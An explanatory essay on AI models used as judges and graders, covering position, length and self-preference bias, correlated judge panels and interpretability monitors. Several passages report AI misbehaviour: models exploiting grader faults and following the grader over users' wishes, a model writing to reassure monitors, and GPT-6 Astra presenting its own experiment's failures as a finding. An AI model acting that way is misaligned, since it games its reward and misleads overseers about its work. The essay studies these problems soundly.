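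It helps to have a standard that outsiders can read and criticise. Anthropic admits that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", but it has published its test questions and its instructions to the grader. A critic who thinks the topics favour one party can replace them and run the test again. Nobody can do the same with the GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content", and a company that loses a contract because of it may not know what to change.

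Developers can train a model to pass a published test. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as to test them. A model could become balanced on the published topics and stay one-sided on others. The companies also write and grade their own tests, and they have a product to sell. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing the scoring rules in advance, asking people from opposing parties to write new questions, and releasing those questions after the test so that a rejected seller can dispute them.

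## Can AI systems check other AI systems impartially?

OpenAI and Anthropic both used language models to grade the answers in their tests of political neutrality. A language model that grades, ranks or monitors the output of people or other models is called a model judge. AI companies use model judges to compare models for leaderboards, to produce the scores that new models learn from, and to watch for harmful behaviour in models already in use.

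People use AI systems to check other AI systems mainly because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues needed quality scores for 2,000 answers in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). They got the scores from two models for $77.81, and estimated that paying three people to score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

### From instruction to verdict

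A model judge receives an instruction, usually some criteria, and one or more candidate answers, and replies with a verdict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used model judges to compare answers to doctors' questions. They told the judge that it was an expert American physician and gave it eight answers in shuffled order, without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. It then ranked all eight, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

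Whoever writes the criteria influences the result. Asking for completeness favours long answers, and asking for brevity would favour short ones.

Some AI judges compare two answers and output one letter, A or B. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a judge might give A a probability of 52% for one pair of answers and 98% for another. It would normally print A both times. Only someone who can see the probabilities can tell the near tie from the clear win.

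### Judging 100 pairs in both orders

Many model judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Testers can check for this by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time.

Suppose an AI judge compares answers from two models, X and Y, to 100 questions, and sees each pair in both orders. It prefers X's answer both times for 45 questions and Y's both times for 35. For the other 20, its verdict flips when the order changes. How to interpret those 20 depends on whether the judge chose the first or the second answer.

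| The 20 flipped pairs | Result if X always goes first | Result if Y always goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the first answer every time | X wins 65 to 35 | Y wins 55 to 45 |
| Judge chose the first answer in 10 pairs and the second in 10 | X wins 55 to 45 | X wins 55 to 45 |

In the first case, the judge tends to favour the answer shown first, so a tester who used only one order could have made either model win by choosing that order. Testers usually count verdicts that flip when the order is swapped as ties, which leaves X ahead by 45 to 35. That lead is still weak evidence that X is better, because if the two models were equally good, one of them would lead by at least this much about three times in ten.

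In the second case, the judge has no overall lean, but it may be guessing when the answers are close. A judge that guesses gives the same verdict twice about half the time, so 20 flips would suggest that it guessed about 40 times and that about 20 of the 80 steady verdicts matched by chance.

Yang and colleagues had 20 models judge pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, with each pair shown in both orders. Their figures imply that LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, changed its choice when the order was swapped on about 13% of pairs written by other models. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B did so on almost 99%. Such changes are most likely when the answers are close in quality, but Llama 3.2 3B also did no better than chance when one answer was clearly better.

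A judge can pass the swap test and still be unfair. If it always chose the longer answer, for example, it would never flip.

### Length and formatting

Length seems to matter. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, out of eight. Longer answers may deserve part of this advantage, because they can cover more. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

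In 2024 Guiming Chen and colleagues tested whether surface features sway judges by adding decorative formatting or invented references to answers. Both people and models were swayed, to different degrees, so replacing a model judge with a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than other evaluators would. Counting how often a model picks its own answer is a poor measure of this, because a model should pick the better answer even when it wrote that answer itself.

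Yang and colleagues tried to solve this in April 2026 by using only pairs of answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer, and kept pairs whose average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer both when it came first and when it came second, and subtracted how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

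LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer 19.3% of the time and the designated one 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little preference either way. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, was still not impartial, because its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers.

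Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that in the study, more capable models often had "a heavier thumb on the scale". The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers found no clear relationship between how good a model's answers were and how much it favored itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote good answers, was the most biased against itself.

The subtraction can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though the researchers meant it to. Imagine a judge that always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one. It would choose its own answer 100% of the time. When comparing two other models, it would choose the designated answer about half the time, because that answer would be longer about half the time. The measure would report a self-preference of about 50 points, even though the judge selects only for length. So the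 study shows which judges favour their own answers, but it doesn't show why.

### Another model's wrong answer

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026). They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a rival model, and measured the probability that it voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also done worse than the rival. If the judge is simply confused, it should vote for the third model's answer about as often as for its own.

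On the mathematics test MATH500, the model Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only about 20 points of the 54.1% were specific to its own answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 21.4% and other models' about 25%, so it showed no self-preference.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies this way, using 16 models. On average, ordinary error explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The effect fell by almost 99% on MATH500, a mathematics test. But it persisted on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where seven of 11 models still significantly favoured their own wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no self-preference in mathematics, favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU by 23 points.

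The average reduction of almost 99% makes self-preference on MATH500 look closer to zero than it was for some models. A reduction can exceed 100% if the model ends up favouring others, so Llama 3.3 70B's 118% helped to offset Qwen2.5-72B's 63%. The Qwen2.5-72B figure is based on only 20 questions, because the model got so few wrong. Larger models also tended to keep more of their self-preference, and most of the models tested were old by 2026.

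### Eight judges of medical answers

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients, and then ranked all eight answers to every question. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

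First place counts as 1, so a positive bias score means self-preference. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias score is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 is hard to compare with the others. The other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could not have moved them up much more than one place.

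The eight models can't all have been right about their own answers. They placed their own answers above 65% of the competition, but in any ranking of eight answers, each win for one answer is a loss for another, so answers must beat their competitors 50% of the time on average. The researchers have not finished checking the rankings with physicians, so they can't say which judge was right about any particular answer.

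Simple precautions had little effect. When the researchers removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the average bias was 1.26 places. Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias either. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

A model can favour its own writing without identifying it as its own. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, with lower values for more predictable text. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges gave low-perplexity text higher ratings than people did.

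Shared ignorance could have a similar effect. Suppose a model doesn't know that two drugs interact. It will leave the warning out of its answer, and when it acts as judge it won't mark that answer down. It also wouldn't mark down another model's answer for the same omission, so Roytburg and colleagues would class this as ordinary error. The distinction matters for fixing the judge, but a hospital relying on the model to check itself would miss the warning in either case.

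### Related models and human rivals

An AI judge may also favour related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write and score captions for 4,500 images. All 12 favoured their own captions, and some also favoured captions from models in the same family. The researchers suspect that this family preference arises because related models reuse components and training material.

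Developers often train models on text that a stronger model wrote, sometimes one from another company. If the stronger model later judges the new model's answers, it may reward its own style in them. Dawei Li and colleagues named this preference leakage in 2025. According to Tech Times, it can arise when the judge wrote the training text, when the judge and the model that wrote the text belong to the same family, or when one descends from the other. Outsiders can rarely check for it, because most companies don't disclose what they trained on.

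Models may also favour AI-written work over human work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs, such as planning experiments and designing charts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier round suggests how a model might miss its own faults. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

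An AI judge that prefers AI-written work is sometimes right. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who didn't know which were which. Without the editors' verdicts, the AI judge's preference could easily have looked like favouritism.

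### How many judges are in a panel?

One common remedy is to combine the verdicts of several models. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores of *n* judges divides the variance of the error (a measure of its spread) by *n*. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent judges. The panel is therefore worth only

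*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 in this case.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven families made the same errors. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten other judges, but they were still equivalent to far fewer than ten independent judges.

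| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges, invented example | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 judges, invented example | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Nine judges, Kohli | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.206 | 3.5 |

Kohli's panel got 72.0% of the items right, while the best single judge got 71.8%. On two similar tests the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. This comparison slightly understates the usefulness of panels, because identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers. A company without those answers may still use a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge. Some of the errors may also have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which the 100 people disagreed.

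Panels are more useful against self-preference. In the medical study, averaging all eight rankings would reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage from 2.94 places to about 0.37, and leaving out its own ranking would remove the advantage. Koyama and colleagues also reduced bias by combining several caption judges.

### When the grader becomes the target

A biased grader does more damage in training than in a single test. During training, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a grader gives up to ten points for accuracy but also, by mistake, adds one point each time an answer doubles in length. The model can easily write more, but it may lack the knowledge to become more accurate. After many rounds, it may write at enormous length, and its rising score will look like progress.

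A model may also learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July by the safety laboratory Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

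That is good evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but it comes from a single run, and safety training might have changed the result. There are also informal reports about newer models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not be what the user intended. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement.

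Developers can check whether a model is exploiting faults in its grader by also scoring it with a second grader that isn't used in training. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the second grader's don't, the model is probably exploiting a fault in the first. The second grader has to have different faults, because if both graders reward length, a model that learns to write longer answers will raise both scores.

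### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A model that has learned to please graders may also write things that reassure a monitor. One response is to monitor what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team has developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

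Anthropic has an interest in presenting its safety work favourably, so this admission deserves some weight. The tools can still be useful alongside other checks, since they may catch what a monitor reading only the model's answers would miss. But a person or another language model has to read the text the tools produce and decide whether it shows a problem, and a language model may have the same faults in this role as other model judges.

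### The case for model judges

Human judges are not a perfect standard either. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in which people comparing chatbot answers agreed with each other 81% to 82% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time. On that task, replacing a person with the model would have saved a lot of money with little loss of agreement.

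Model judges, like hiring programs, are easier to re-test than managers or fingerprint examiners, because a tester can change one detail, such as the order or length of the answers, and immediately run the judge again. Yang and colleagues also tested whether their 20 models could identify the better of two answers that differed by at least 2.5 points out of ten. Thirteen models were right at least 80% of the time. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate, at 87%, but it also had the strongest self-preference.

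Testers can reduce some of the biases once they have measured them. They can have judges compare every pair in both orders and stop models from grading their own answers. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much less for the other three. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before its verdict was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias. Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results from that method.

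These corrections don't remove errors that all the judges share, which only an outside standard can reveal. In mathematics or programming, that standard can be a proof checker or a test that runs the code. Open-ended work usually needs human graders, who should grade without seeing the model's verdict because reviewers often defer to an algorithm. They need to grade only a sample. At the rates Yang and colleagues assumed, three people could grade a random 100 of the 2,000 answers for between $250 and $375.
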